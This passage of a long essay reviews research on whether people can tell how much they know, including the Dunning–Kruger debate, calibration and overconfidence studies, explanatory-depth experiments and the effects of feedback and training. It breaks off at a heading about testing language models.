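Several later experiments also found that people miss the delay, but one by the psychologists Bryce and Bratzke casts doubt on the explanation. People marked the events of each trial on a timeline. They missed the delay when a sound came before a visual signal but noticed it when the order was reversed. A single bottleneck in awareness should produce the same error in both orders, so the error may arise partly when people recall the trial. All of these experiments are also demanding, since people have to do two tasks as fast as they can and then reconstruct events that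 lasted about a second.

On either explanation, a driver who is deciding how to answer a passenger's question may brake late without feeling slow. Asking the driver afterwards wouldn't help much, because the driver would sincerely report having reacted as soon as the brake lights ahead came on.

### Sudden and gradual loss

One would expect people to notice a sudden loss and miss a gradual one, and the evidence on slow decline largely fits this. Glaucoma can take 10 to 15 years to develop, and some patients even say that their sight has improved. Michel and colleagues compare this to how people miss a large change in a picture when it happens slowly enough. By the time patients have lost much of their field of view, they expect to see only what remains.

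A similar adjustment might explain why sleepiness ratings level off. After a week of short nights, people may take "normal" to mean how they felt the day before. Or they may really have stopped getting sleepier, as the brain waves suggest. Asking them to compare themselves with how they felt before the experiment could help distinguish these explanations.

People often fail to notice even a sudden loss. A stroke can take away half of the visual field in minutes, and many patients don't notice at first. People also miss the delay between two tasks, which comes and goes within a second. Suddenness helps people notice a loss only if they still have an accurate expectation and enough spare attention to compare it with what is happening.

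Lack of oxygen at high altitude is dangerous because it can impair a pilot's judgement within minutes while leaving the pilot feeling well, or even unusually cheerful. Air forces therefore have trainees breathe low-oxygen air under supervision to learn which symptoms they get first, such as tingling fingers or dimming sight. A pilot who recognises these symptoms can reach for the oxygen mask without first judging how clearly they are thinking.

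## Whether the least competent are the least aware of it

Someone who has never learned to reason well has no better state to compare with, unlike a pilot short of oxygen, who can compare how they feel with how they normally feel. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that unskilled people carry a "dual burden": they do badly, and they lack the skill to notice it. If this claim, now known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, is right, the people who know least are also the least reliable judges of whether they know enough.

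### Four tests at Cornell

In Kruger and Dunning's first study, 65 Cornell University undergraduates rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored them by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The students also rated their own ability to recognise what is funny compared with other students, on a percentile scale from 0 to 99, with 50 as average. The lowest-scoring quarter were at the 12th percentile on average, meaning that they did better than about 12% of the group, but they placed themselves at the 58th.

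People can disagree about whether a joke is funny, so the other studies used tests with right answers. The logic questions came from a guide to the law school admission test, and the grammar questions came from a guide to a teachers' exam. In the card problems, participants had to choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other."

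| | Logic, 45 students | Grammar, 84 students | Card problems, 140 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter: actual percentile / their estimate | 12 / 62 | 10 / 61 | 13 / 53 |
| Top quarter: actual percentile / their estimate | 86 / 68 | 89 / 70 | 90 / 79 |
| Bottom quarter: right answers / their estimate | 9.6 / 14.2 of 20 | 9.2 / 12.9 of 20 | 0.3 / 5.5 of 10 |
| Top quarter: right answers / their estimate | 16.9 / 14.0 of 20 | 16.4 / 16.9 of 20 | 10 / about 9 of 10 |

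Kruger and Dunning explain the bottom quarter's errors by pointing out that people need to know the rules of grammar both to write a correct sentence and to see that a sentence is wrong. They didn't expect this explanation to hold in every field. A poor golfer can tell a shot was bad when the ball lands on the hood of a car, and nearly everyone who can't translate Slovenian proverbs knows it, because they have no idea where to start. The explanation applies to people who know enough to produce an answer but not enough to check it.

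To test it, they invited the top and bottom quarters of the grammar group back to grade five other students' tests. The grades given by the bottom quarter correlated with the real scores at 0.37 on average, compared with 0.66 for the top quarter. Seeing the other tests led the top quarter to raise their estimates of their own rank, apparently because they had assumed everyone else did as well as they had. The bottom quarter saw better work than their own but didn't lower their estimates.

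The main evidence for the explanation came from training. After the card problems, a random half of the 140 students spent about ten minutes learning how to test such rules, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then marked their own answers right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, trained students judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly on average, while untrained students judged 3.5 correctly. The trained students lowered their estimate of how many answers they had right from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

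This shows that the students needed logic to mark a logic test. But the training worked much like an answer key, which would let anyone find their mistakes. It doesn't show why untrained students thought they had more than half right instead of concluding that they couldn't tell. Kruger and Dunning reply that people choose the answer that seems best to them, so unless they notice a mistake they assume they have done well.

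### The same pattern without special blindness

Critics object that the pattern could arise even if people at every level of skill were equally bad at judging themselves. Suppose that self-estimates average the 60th percentile and rise only 0.2 points for each point of true standing:

Self-estimate = 60 + 0.2 × (true standing − 50)

| | True standing | Self-estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 12.5 | 52.5 | +40 |
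| Second quarter | 37.5 | 57.5 | +20 |
| Third quarter | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0 |
| Top quarter | 87.5 | 67.5 | −20 |

Everyone here estimates their standing by the same rule, so nobody is less aware of it than anyone else. Of the bottom quarter's 40-point error, 10 points come from an optimism that everyone shares. The other 30 arise because people have little idea where they stand and guess something near the middle. This is regression to the mean: when two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other.

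Kruger and Dunning had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that regression alone would produce equally large errors in the top and bottom quarters, which wasn't what they found. In the example, though, the shared optimism makes the error twice as large at the bottom as at the top. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that regression, combined with people's tendency to rate themselves above average, could explain the pattern. Kruger and Dunning reanalysed their data and replied that regression didn't adequately explain the results.

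*The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital survey that comes close to an extreme version of the example. More than 2,000 visitors took a quiz about Covid-19. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but people rated their own knowledge at about 7 out of 10 however much they knew. Subtracting the scores from these ratings makes the least informed seem to overestimate themselves the most. Yet when the visitors rated their certainty about each answer, those who did worst were considerably less certain than those who did best.

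The gap also looks smaller when researchers count right answers. Fortune (2023) points out that both the top and bottom quarters on the logic test thought they had about 14 of 20 right. The bottom quarter overestimated their scores by about 20 percentage points and the top quarter underestimated theirs by about 15, so neither group was much more accurate than the other.

Luck can exaggerate the pattern further. Suppose a student who usually gets 10 of 20 questions right guesses badly one day and gets 7. If she estimates 10, she joins the low scorers and seems to overrate herself by 3, even though she knows her usual score exactly. Bad luck explains her error only if she was judging her general ability. The researchers asked how many answers were right on this test, and someone who could monitor each answer would have noticed that it was going badly.

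### Analyses that try to separate the explanations

In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski looked for signs of poor self-knowledge that regression to the mean can't produce. If people of low ability have less insight, their self-estimates should be more scattered, or the line relating estimates to ability should bend at the low end. Gignac and Zajenkowski compared the self-rated and tested intelligence of 929 people and found little sign of either. But Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that the even scatter probably came from how they converted people's answers into IQ points. They used a linear scale, but a normal, bell-shaped one would probably have fitted better.

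In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths gave Kruger and Dunning's grammar questions to 3,515 people online and the logic questions to 3,543. They then compared two models of how people estimate their scores. In both models, people combine a prior belief about their ability with sometimes mistaken impressions of which answers were right.

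The pattern can appear even if everyone misjudges their answers equally often. Suppose people misjudge 40% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones. Someone who gets 5 of 20 questions right will recognise 3 of those and mistake 6 of their 15 wrong answers for right ones, so they will overestimate their score as 9. Someone who gets 18 right will recognise about 11 and mistake about 1 wrong answer for a right one, so they will underestimate their score as about 12. The psychology blog Replication Index points out that people who get everything right have no mistakes to overlook.

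Jansen and colleagues' second model lets low scorers misjudge more of their answers, as Kruger and Dunning's explanation requires. It fitted both sets of results better. For grammar, the best version was

Share misjudged = 45% − 10% × share of answers right

By this formula, someone with 5 of 20 right misjudges 42.5% of their answers and someone with 18 right misjudges 36%. Pure guessing would give 50%, so even the best scorers have poor insight. Letting the rate vary with skill reduced the model's total squared error by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. With thousands of people, this is strong statistical evidence that the rate differs with skill, but the difference is small. The evidence is also indirect, because Jansen and colleagues asked people for their total score, not which answers they thought were right.

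In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) did ask people how confident they were in each answer. Their 151 students and graduates first attempted 48 visual puzzles, which measured their skill. They then attempted 90 more, rating their confidence from 1 to 4 after each, and finally estimated their overall performance. Because the researchers measured skill and overestimation on different puzzles, bad luck on the first set couldn't make people seem to overestimate themselves on the second.

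Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more, so luck wasn't the whole explanation. They were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But they used about the same share of the information they had as skilled people did, as measured by the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. Differences in self-monitoring didn't explain their overestimates. The weakest solvers gave an average confidence of about 2.3, the same as the strongest solvers gave when they were wrong.

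McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the weakest solvers were suitably humble. Their evidence is good on discrimination but weaker on two other points. A rating of 2.3 out of 4 doesn't correspond to a particular chance of being right, so it can't show whether people who barely beat guessing were overconfident. The ratio is also unreliable for individuals, as Rahnev found, so measuring it over only 90 puzzles could have hidden a modest link with skill.

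Recent work hasn't ended the dispute:

- Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a conference poster, report that low scorers among 383 students taking an English test were confident in their right and wrong answers alike. They take this as support for the dual burden.
- McIntosh and colleagues gave 537 people in the UK 30 true-or-false questions about viruses and probability. Those who knew less were less confident, even after the researchers allowed for their having more wrong answers, but their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly.
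- *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* argues that the effect can't be an artefact, because autistic employees judged themselves more accurately than others and an artefact would affect both groups equally. That doesn't follow. In the worked example, a group whose estimates averaged 50 and not 60 would show an error of 30 points at the bottom and not 40, with no difference in how well its members could tell who stood where.
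- Chris Dawson and David de Meza corrected large datasets for randomness in both scores and self-estimates. According to the University of Bath, they found that more able people tend to be the most overconfident, the reverse of the usual claim.

Several of these analyses still find poorer self-monitoring at low skill, but they disagree about whether it causes the overestimates.

| | Do low scorers tell right answers from wrong ones less well? | Does that explain why they overestimate themselves? |
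|---|---|---|
| Kruger and Dunning | Yes | Yes, in their view |
| Jansen and colleagues | Yes, slightly, judging by their total scores | In small part |
| McIntosh and colleagues, puzzles | Yes | No |
| McIntosh and colleagues, viruses | Yes | No, since low scorers were less confident |
| Coutinho and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in their view |

### Hard questions, easy questions and noise

Psychologists had found a similar pattern in the 1970s when they compared tasks rather than people. Confidence tends to be too high on hard questions and about right, or even too low, on easy ones. They call this the hard–easy effect. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) treats the Dunning–Kruger effect as a consequence of the hard–easy effect, because a task that is easy for a skilled person is hard for an unskilled one.

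In 1994 Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that random error in people's judgements can make the same set of answers look both overconfident and underconfident. Suppose someone answers 100 questions at each of three levels of difficulty. Her impression of her chances is correct, but her confidence varies randomly around it.

| Her real chance of being right | Times she says 60% | Times she says 75% | Times she says 90% | Her average confidence |
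|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 30 | 10 | 67.5% |
| 75% | 30 | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| 90% | 10 | 30 | 60 | 82.5% |
| Share she gets right | 67.5% | 75% | 82.5% | |

In this example, a person's confidence and accuracy both average 75%, so she has no overall bias towards overconfidence or underconfidence. A researcher who looks only at the answers she gave with 90% confidence will find that 82.5% are right, and may call her overconfident. Her average confidence is also 82.5% on the questions she had a 90% chance of getting right, so a researcher who looks only at those may call her underconfident. She also shows a hard–easy effect, with confidence 7.5 points too high on the hardest questions and 7.5 points too low on the easiest.

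Noise of this kind can't explain overconfidence across a whole set of questions, because the errors cancel out. If her average confidence had been 85%, she would have been 10 points overconfident no matter how anyone sorted her answers.

### Trick questions

Even overall overconfidence may result from the choice of questions. People learn that a country's best-known city is usually its capital. Suppose this is true of 80% of countries, and someone always names the best-known city and says they are 80% sure. If asked about every country, they would be perfectly calibrated. But if a researcher chooses exceptions, such as Australia, for half the questions, the same person gets 50% right and seems overconfident by 30 percentage points.

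Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues made this argument in 1991. They asked students which of two randomly drawn German cities was larger and found almost no overconfidence. On general-knowledge questions that researchers had picked, the same students were about 14 points overconfident. Peter Juslin independently reached a similar conclusion. A review he published with two colleagues in 2000 found that difficulty alone didn't explain the difference in overconfidence between picked and randomly drawn questions.

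Choosing questions at random doesn't always remove overconfidence. In 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked people to compare randomly chosen pairs of American states. People were still overconfident, especially about which state had the higher rate of high school graduation. They may have relied on their general impressions of the states, which were little help in judging graduation rates.

Kruger and Dunning also answer Gigerenzer's argument that overconfidence disappears when people estimate how many answers they got right instead of the chance that each one is right. Their students made such estimates and still guessed too high overall, although on the logic test the average estimate was 13.3 correct answers, close to the actual average of 12.9. This reply doesn't answer the objection about trick questions, because people who write admission tests deliberately include tempting wrong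 answers.

Overconfidence on misleading questions is still a real error for someone who has to answer them. A specialist mainly sees patients whose illnesses puzzled other doctors, so a rule of thumb that works for patients in general may often fail with hers. She can't detect this by examining how sure she feels about a diagnosis, but she could allow for it by remembering why these patients came to her.

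### Three kinds of overconfidence

"Overconfidence" also covers three different mistakes, which Don Moore and Paul Healy separated in 2008. People overestimate when they think they did better than they did. They overplace themselves when they wrongly think they did better than others. They are overprecise when they are too sure that their beliefs are correct. For example, they may give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right number, when far fewer than 90% of those ranges do.

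Overestimating one's score and overestimating one's standing relative to others often move in opposite directions. Suppose everyone gets 3 of 10 on a hard quiz. Someone who doesn't know their score might guess 4. Knowing even less about other people, they might guess 5 for the average. They then overestimate their score and still think they are below average. If everyone gets 9 on an easy quiz, the same uncertainty might lead them to guess 8 for themselves and 7 for the others, so they underestimate their score and think they are above average. Moore and Healy found this reversal when they gave people quizzes.

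Kruger and Dunning's most striking figures concern how people ranked themselves against others. But a student who asks whether she has revised enough needs to know whether she will pass, and she may be right about that even if she wrongly thinks she is above average. People's estimates of how many questions they got right are more relevant to her question, and those figures are less extreme.

### Wanting to look competent

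People may also claim to know enough because it makes a good impression. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that people deceive themselves to deceive others more convincingly. Dawson and de Meza build on this idea in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, and ask why listeners believe sincere claims when self-deception is so common. They argue that overconfidence can result from trying to signal ability that others can't see, and that able people have the most reason to send this signal. Fear of losses then holds people back from taking risks, but this caution often stays hidden, so it doesn't spoil the impression.

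If people were only pretending to rate themselves highly, paying them to be accurate should stop it. *When 1,173 US adults in a 2022 study could bet on beating* (Brown, 2026) describes a study in which people could bet money on doing better than the average person in a science test. The people who disagreed most with scientific consensus overrated their knowledge the most, and their bets earned them less as a result. Jansen and colleagues also cite work in which payment didn't make self-assessments more accurate. In the study by McIntosh and colleagues, puzzle solvers answered under anonymous codes with nobody watching, yet still placed themselves at the 58th percentile on average.

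So pretence explains little of the overestimation in these studies. A wish to look competent could still explain some of it, because people who have convinced themselves that they are competent will bet on that belief. Everyday questions put more pressure on people than anonymous tests do. For example, a driver who honks and then tells a passenger "I don't know enough" admits to having honked without good reason.

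### What is left of the excess

After these corrections, little of the bottom quarter's large error requires special blindness to explain it. The small difference that Jansen and colleagues found remains, and McIntosh and colleagues describe the similar differences found by other researchers as negligible in practice. Some optimism about rank also remains, but people at all skill levels share it.

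The best-supported difference is that less skilled people are worse at telling which of their answers are wrong. This matters even if they aren't overconfident. A weak student may correctly say that she has about half the answers right, but spend her remaining time checking the ones that are already right. Her introspection fails because she has less information about each answer, and there is little evidence that weak students use the information they have less well.

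Skilled people can overrate themselves too. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) write that in their experience even researchers with good statistical training think they understand linear regression better than they do.

Confident mistakes also remain after correction when people follow a wrong rule. Students in the bottom quarter on the card problems got an average of 0.3 out of 10 right but thought they had got 5.5, and people who fail such problems usually make the same few choices rather than guess. McIntosh and colleagues accept that low skill can go with high confidence in cases like this. *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a study of the test that includes the bat-and-ball problem, found that giving the intuitive wrong answers also predicted overconfidence.

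*The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is Probably Not Real* (McGill University, 2021) reports Dunning's view that the effect has more to do with being misinformed than with being uninformed. People asked for the boiling point of mercury usually know that they don't know it, while someone asked for the capital of Scotland may confidently say Glasgow. By the same reasoning, the student revising for her exam is more likely to be caught out by a formula she has learned wrongly than by a chapter she hasn't opened.

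## Whether asking, explaining or practising brings gaps to light

A student who has learned a formula wrongly might discover the mistake when a friend asks how sure she is of it, when she tries to derive it, or when she gets her exam back. If the friend's question is enough to make her notice it, she already had the knowledge she needed but hadn't used it. She probably couldn't have found the mistake by introspection if she learns of it only by failing or being corrected.

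In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017) distinguish retrievable from unretrievable unknowns with the example of an analyst judging whether Iraq has nuclear weapons. She may know that such weapons need enriched uranium but not ask herself whether Iraq has any. This unknown is retrievable, because a reminder would make her realise that she doesn't know. Someone who has never heard of enriched uranium would need to be taught why it matters, so for them the unknown is unretrievable.

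On the monitoring view, a general question such as "Do you know enough?" should often reveal gaps, but it didn't do so for the readers who had only half the arguments about a school. On the other two views, a question helps only if it gives people new cues or a hint of what is missing.

### Trying to explain how something works

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied how well people think they understand everyday things such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. People learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood 48 items. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after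 they tried to explain. Psychologists call the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

Most later researchers have left out the test question and the expert's account, which could expose a gap to anyone. People still rate their understanding lower after only attempting an explanation.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004) likewise write in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults judge these other kinds of knowledge much more accurately. One likely reason is that someone who wonders whether they know a capital can test this in a second by trying to name it, while few people run through the workings of a zipper before saying that they understand it.

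People may also answer an easier question than the one the researcher meant. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how radio waves carry sound. People report less understanding when the question is explicitly about the mechanism. Some of the illusion may therefore arise because people correctly report that they know how to use a thing, and researchers score this as a mistaken claim to know how it works.

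The usual account of why people rate their understanding lower after explaining something is that they find gaps in their knowledge as they write. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this in three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. People rated their understanding of six things, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining one of the things. The first two experiments used only mechanical devices, while the third also included snow, earthquakes, immigration and trade with China.

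| Average fall in rated understanding, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing people had explained | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| The things they hadn't explained | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| All six things, after copying out text | no such group | 0.19 | 0.15 |

After trying to explain a zipper, people became less sure that they understood either zippers or snow, though explaining a zipper can't reveal what someone doesn't know about snow. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers even rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher afterwards and their understanding of everything else lower, and the same happened with snow. Part of the fall in ratings came from rating the same things twice, perhaps because people take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high.

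Meyers and colleagues suggest that people generalise from a feeling of ignorance about one thing to the rest of what they know. But people may not need to fail at an explanation to become less confident about other things. Meyers and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Roeder and Nelson in which explaining how to boil an egg, which most people can do, also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other things. The study had no group that explained nothing, so the ratings may have fallen because people rated things twice.

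These results fit the cue view best. Trying to explain something makes people feel new effort or difficulty, which they take as a sign of how much they know in general. They become humbler, but that is poor evidence that they have located a gap. We also can't tell from the ratings whether people were right to doubt their knowledge of snow. Meyers and colleagues didn't measure how long the effect lasts and suspect that it fades quickly. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) tried three times to replicate one claimed benefit of explaining, that people become more moderate about a policy after trying to explain it, and failed each time.

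### Listing what one doesn't know

Walters and colleagues asked more directly about gaps. In their first study, 134 students answered ten two-option questions and said how likely each answer was to be right. For three of the questions, they also typed out whatever made them more or less confident. At the end, they rated each reason on a scale from 1 (about something completely known) to 7 (about something completely unknown).

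Most students wrote more about what they knew than about what they didn't. On the three questions, they were 67.4% confident and got 62.2% right. For each extra point in a student's average rating of unknowns, confidence was about 3 percentage points lower and overconfidence nearly 4 points lower. Two independent judges scored the balance of the students' reasons. This balance accounted for 2% of the differences in confidence between students, and adding the ratings of unknowns raised this to 15%. This fits poorly with Koriat's claim that confidence depends mainly on how well a person's considerations agree, though the students listed only two or three reasons per question.

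The study can't show that thinking about unknowns lowered anyone's confidence, since students who already felt unsure may have gone looking for reasons. The researchers also hadn't predicted that, among each student's three answers, those for which the student had considered more unknowns would be more likely to be right, by about 3 percentage points for each point on the scale. Students were therefore less confident about answers that were slightly better, whereas a useful warning would lower confidence in the worse ones. Three questions per student are too few to make much of this.

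The other two studies were experiments. In Study 2, 254 people answered eight questions with four options each. Before saying how confident they were, some had to write down two pieces of missing information that would help them choose. For a question about car engines, the instructions gave the example "I don't know what a CX-5 is." Others had to write two reasons in favour of an option they had rejected, an older technique called considering the alternative. In Study 3, 250 people answered ten questions with no prompt and then ten more with one of the two prompts.

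| | Average confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Study 2, listing unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| Study 2, considering the alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Study 3, before and after listing unknowns | 67.8%, then 62.8% | 62.3%, then 62.0% | 5.5, then 0.8 points |
| Study 3, before and after considering the alternative | 68.0%, then 66.0% | 63.5%, then 62.6% | 4.5, then 3.4 points |

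Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence by 8 points in Study 2, or about 0.4 standard deviations, and by nearly 5 points in Study 3. In Study 2, almost half of the reduction came from a rise in correct answers that could easily have been chance. In Study 3, all of it came from lower confidence. Listing unknowns lowered confidence more than considering the alternative did, but the difference in how much the two prompts reduced overconfidence could have been chance in both studies.

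Considering the alternative, when it works, seems to work differently. Someone who corrects a wrong answer after arguing against it has found the error by thinking more about the question, not by examining how sure they felt. In the 1980 experiment that introduced the technique, people who argued against their own answer got 69.7% right, compared with 62.9% for those who didn't. In Study 2 it also improved accuracy without changing confidence, but in Study 3 it didn't improve accuracy.

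Walters and colleagues checked where the prompt lowered confidence, because one that made people less sure of everything would be of limited use. Study 3 drew its questions at random from nine subjects. On the four where people were normally overconfident, such as the calories in food, listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. On the other five, where people were well calibrated or slightly underconfident, the change was only 1.3 points and could have been chance. The researchers conclude that the prompt lowers confidence only where it is too high. That is plausible, but the difference between the two sets of subjects fell just short of statistical significance, so the effect may be less selective than it looks.

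If it is selective, people had some knowledge of their gaps and weren't consulting it. This is the best evidence so far for the monitoring view's claim that asking can bring out overlooked doubts. The prompt didn't name the missing facts, so it was nearly as general as "Do you know enough?", but it presupposed that something was missing and required two examples. A supporter of the cue view can say that trying to produce examples created the signal, because when people knew a subject well, they struggled to think of anything important they lacked and took the struggle as a good sign.

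A driver who asks "Do I know enough to honk?" can say "yes" and stop there, but one prompted to name two things they can't see from behind the other car would probably mention the road in front of it. All drivers know that pedestrians cross roads, so the driver could have thought of someone like the woman with the stroller. Walters and colleagues therefore expect the prompt to fail when people know too little about a subject to recognise what they lack.

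### Thoughts that nobody attends to

Some gaps may go unreported because people don't pay attention to their own thinking. In one experiment, many viewers who were busy with another task failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene, though anyone who looks for the gorilla sees it. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, proposes that people can't report many mental events for the same reason, but could if they learned to attend to them.

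Morris gives the example of someone estimating how common murders are. She tries to think of cases and bases her estimate on how easily they come to mind, usually without being able to say that she did so. Morris doesn't expect her ever to observe how her memory retrieves a case, but she might learn to notice that she is relying on ease. This would also help people judge whether they know enough, because a student who noticed that she was relying on how easy a page felt could discount that feeling.

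The evidence that training improves introspection is indirect, and Morris calls it suggestive at best. Therapists and meditation teachers have long assumed that people can learn to notice automatic thoughts, and their clients report learning to do so. People also show less choice blindness after long guided interviews about their experience. In other studies, people reported their biased attitudes quite accurately after researchers told them to attend to their reactions. In each case, people might have become better at guessing about their minds, not at observing them. To test this, Morris suggests giving outside observers the same training and checking whether it helps people judge their own minds more than it helps them judge someone else's.

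Observing one's own thoughts is also much harder than looking for a gorilla. Mental events are faint and may last a tenth of a second or less, and the person has to watch them while doing something else. People who try tend to theorise about themselves instead of observing, as Nisbett and Wilson described. In the guided interviews, describing a single moment often takes more than half an hour.

Even untrained people have some awareness of their own biases. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) gave 727 people tasks that produce 11 well-known biases, such as letting one good quality colour the judgement of others. Participants then reported whether and how each bias had influenced them. Their reports correlated with the actual effects at 0.3 to 0.45. Some people were almost perfectly accurate, but these correlations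 leave about four-fifths or more of the variation unexplained.

Morris's proposal applies to things that happen in the mind, such as a feeling of ease or a brief doubt the student had while revising. It doesn't apply to a chapter she never knew was on the syllabus, so paying better attention to her thinking couldn't reveal it.

### Feedback on confidence

Patients often learn from a failed test that they have lost part of their sight, and healthy people might also learn from their results how far to trust their confidence. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) had 443 people judge whether a grid contained more Xs or more Os and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. About half learned after each trial whether they had been right. Another 75 people did 500 trials of the same task a day for seven days.

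Feedback improved calibration, in the sense that people who were better at the task became more likely to be the more confident ones. But it didn't improve discrimination, since even after a week, people who had received feedback were no better than the others at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They seem to have learned how confident to be overall, but nothing new about which answers to be confident in.

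*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) had reported that training could improve people's confidence judgements. Over eight sessions, 29 people judged which of two images was brighter and earned points when their confidence matched their accuracy. Another 32 earned points for the brightness judgements alone. The first group's confidence became better at distinguishing their correct answers from their errors, as measured by the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. Their confidence ratings also improved on a memory task that they hadn't trained on.

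Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Metacognitive Improvement* (2022) and found that the improvement had come all at once, at the start of the first training session, and hadn't grown over the other seven. At that same moment, people began to earn rewards for their ratings, and the meaning of the lowest rating changed. In the opening test, a 1 meant very low confidence, which amounts to a guess when choosing between two images, but under the reward scheme it meant being certain of having chosen wrongly. Someone who was guessing now had a reason to give a higher rating, and this alone could have distorted the measure.

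Rouy and colleagues repeated the training with the same rewards and scale throughout, and found moderate evidence that it had no effect on discrimination. They trained only 18 people, so a small benefit remains possible. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* gives some reason to think that any real improvement would carry over to other tasks, since people who are good at judging their accuracy on one task tend to be good at it on others, though the overlap is only partial.

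### Forecasting world events

The best-known success in calibration training comes from a tournament run for US intelligence agencies. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years, on questions such as who would become the next pope. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time.

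The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour of online training before they began. The training encouraged them to consider how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions and use statistical models where they could. It also warned them about overconfidence and tested them, with feedback. People working alone were 4.3 points overconfident without training and 2.0 points with it. For people in teams, the figures were 2.8 and 0.7. The benefit lasted for the whole forecasting year.

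Most of the gain came from lower confidence, since training reduced average confidence by about 1.5 points and raised accuracy by less than 1. Accuracy generally rose with confidence, so the forecasters could tell strong forecasts from weak ones, except at the highest confidence levels. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, but those made with complete certainty came true only 84%. Forecasters' sense of their own expertise on a question also had little to do with their accuracy.

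Moore and colleagues suspect that regular feedback was important, because every forecaster received scores as questions closed. Yet people with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. The forecasters were also unusually educated and keen, and even those who worked alone without training did better than people in most laboratory studies. So nobody knows which part of the arrangement made them well calibrated. Much of the training also had little to do with introspection. Someone who looks up how often governments have survived similar crises, for example, is using facts about the world to correct their confidence.

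Whether such gains carry over depends on how different the new task is. Training helped across the tournament's questions, which ranged from Greek politics to North Korean weapons, but all of them were forecasts with the same format and scoring. In earlier experiments, people practised calibration for many hours (22 one-hour sessions in one case), but Moore and colleagues report that the benefits faded and extended little to other kinds of task.

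A report by the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to policy, compares US weather forecasters with doctors to show how much feedback matters. When the forecasters said there was an 80% chance of rain, it rained about 80% of the time. When nine doctors were 80% sure that a patient had pneumonia, they were right about 20% of the time. The forecasters learn within hours whether they were right, while the doctors often had to wait much longer. But the doctors also had more reason to lean towards predicting pneumonia than forecasters have to overpredict rain, because missing pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

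### Doubt in the wrong place

Training that mainly lowers confidence will hurt people who weren't overconfident to begin with. The Behavioural Insights Team describes a 2024 study by Kelly and Mandel in which calibration training helped overconfident intelligence analysts but made underconfident ones even less confident on some tasks. An analyst who knows the answer but says "it's hard to tell" can do as much harm as one who is wrongly sure. Similarly, a student who doubts herself too much may waste study time on chapters she already knows.

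Lowering confidence can be harmful even when a person is overconfident on average. Suppose Paul, from the earlier example, learns that he is 17 points overconfident and subtracts 17 points from every rating.

| | Before | After | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| His 60 surer answers | 95% | 78% | 90% |
| His other 40 answers | 75% | 58% | 40% |
| All 100 answers | 87% | 70% | 70% |

His overconfidence disappears and his Brier score improves from about 0.20 to 0.17, but he is no better at telling his right answers from his wrong ones. With a rule of acting only when he is at least 80% sure, he used to act on 60 answers, 54 of them right, and now acts on none. With a rule of acting whenever he is more than 50% sure, he still acts on all 100, including the 24 wrong answers in the second group.

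Paul needs to adjust his confidence slightly for the answers he is surer of and a lot for the others. He can't work out the size of these adjustments by asking himself how sure he feels, because he has always felt fairly sure of both groups. He would have to record his confidence ratings and check them against the results.

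## Language models tested on the same question

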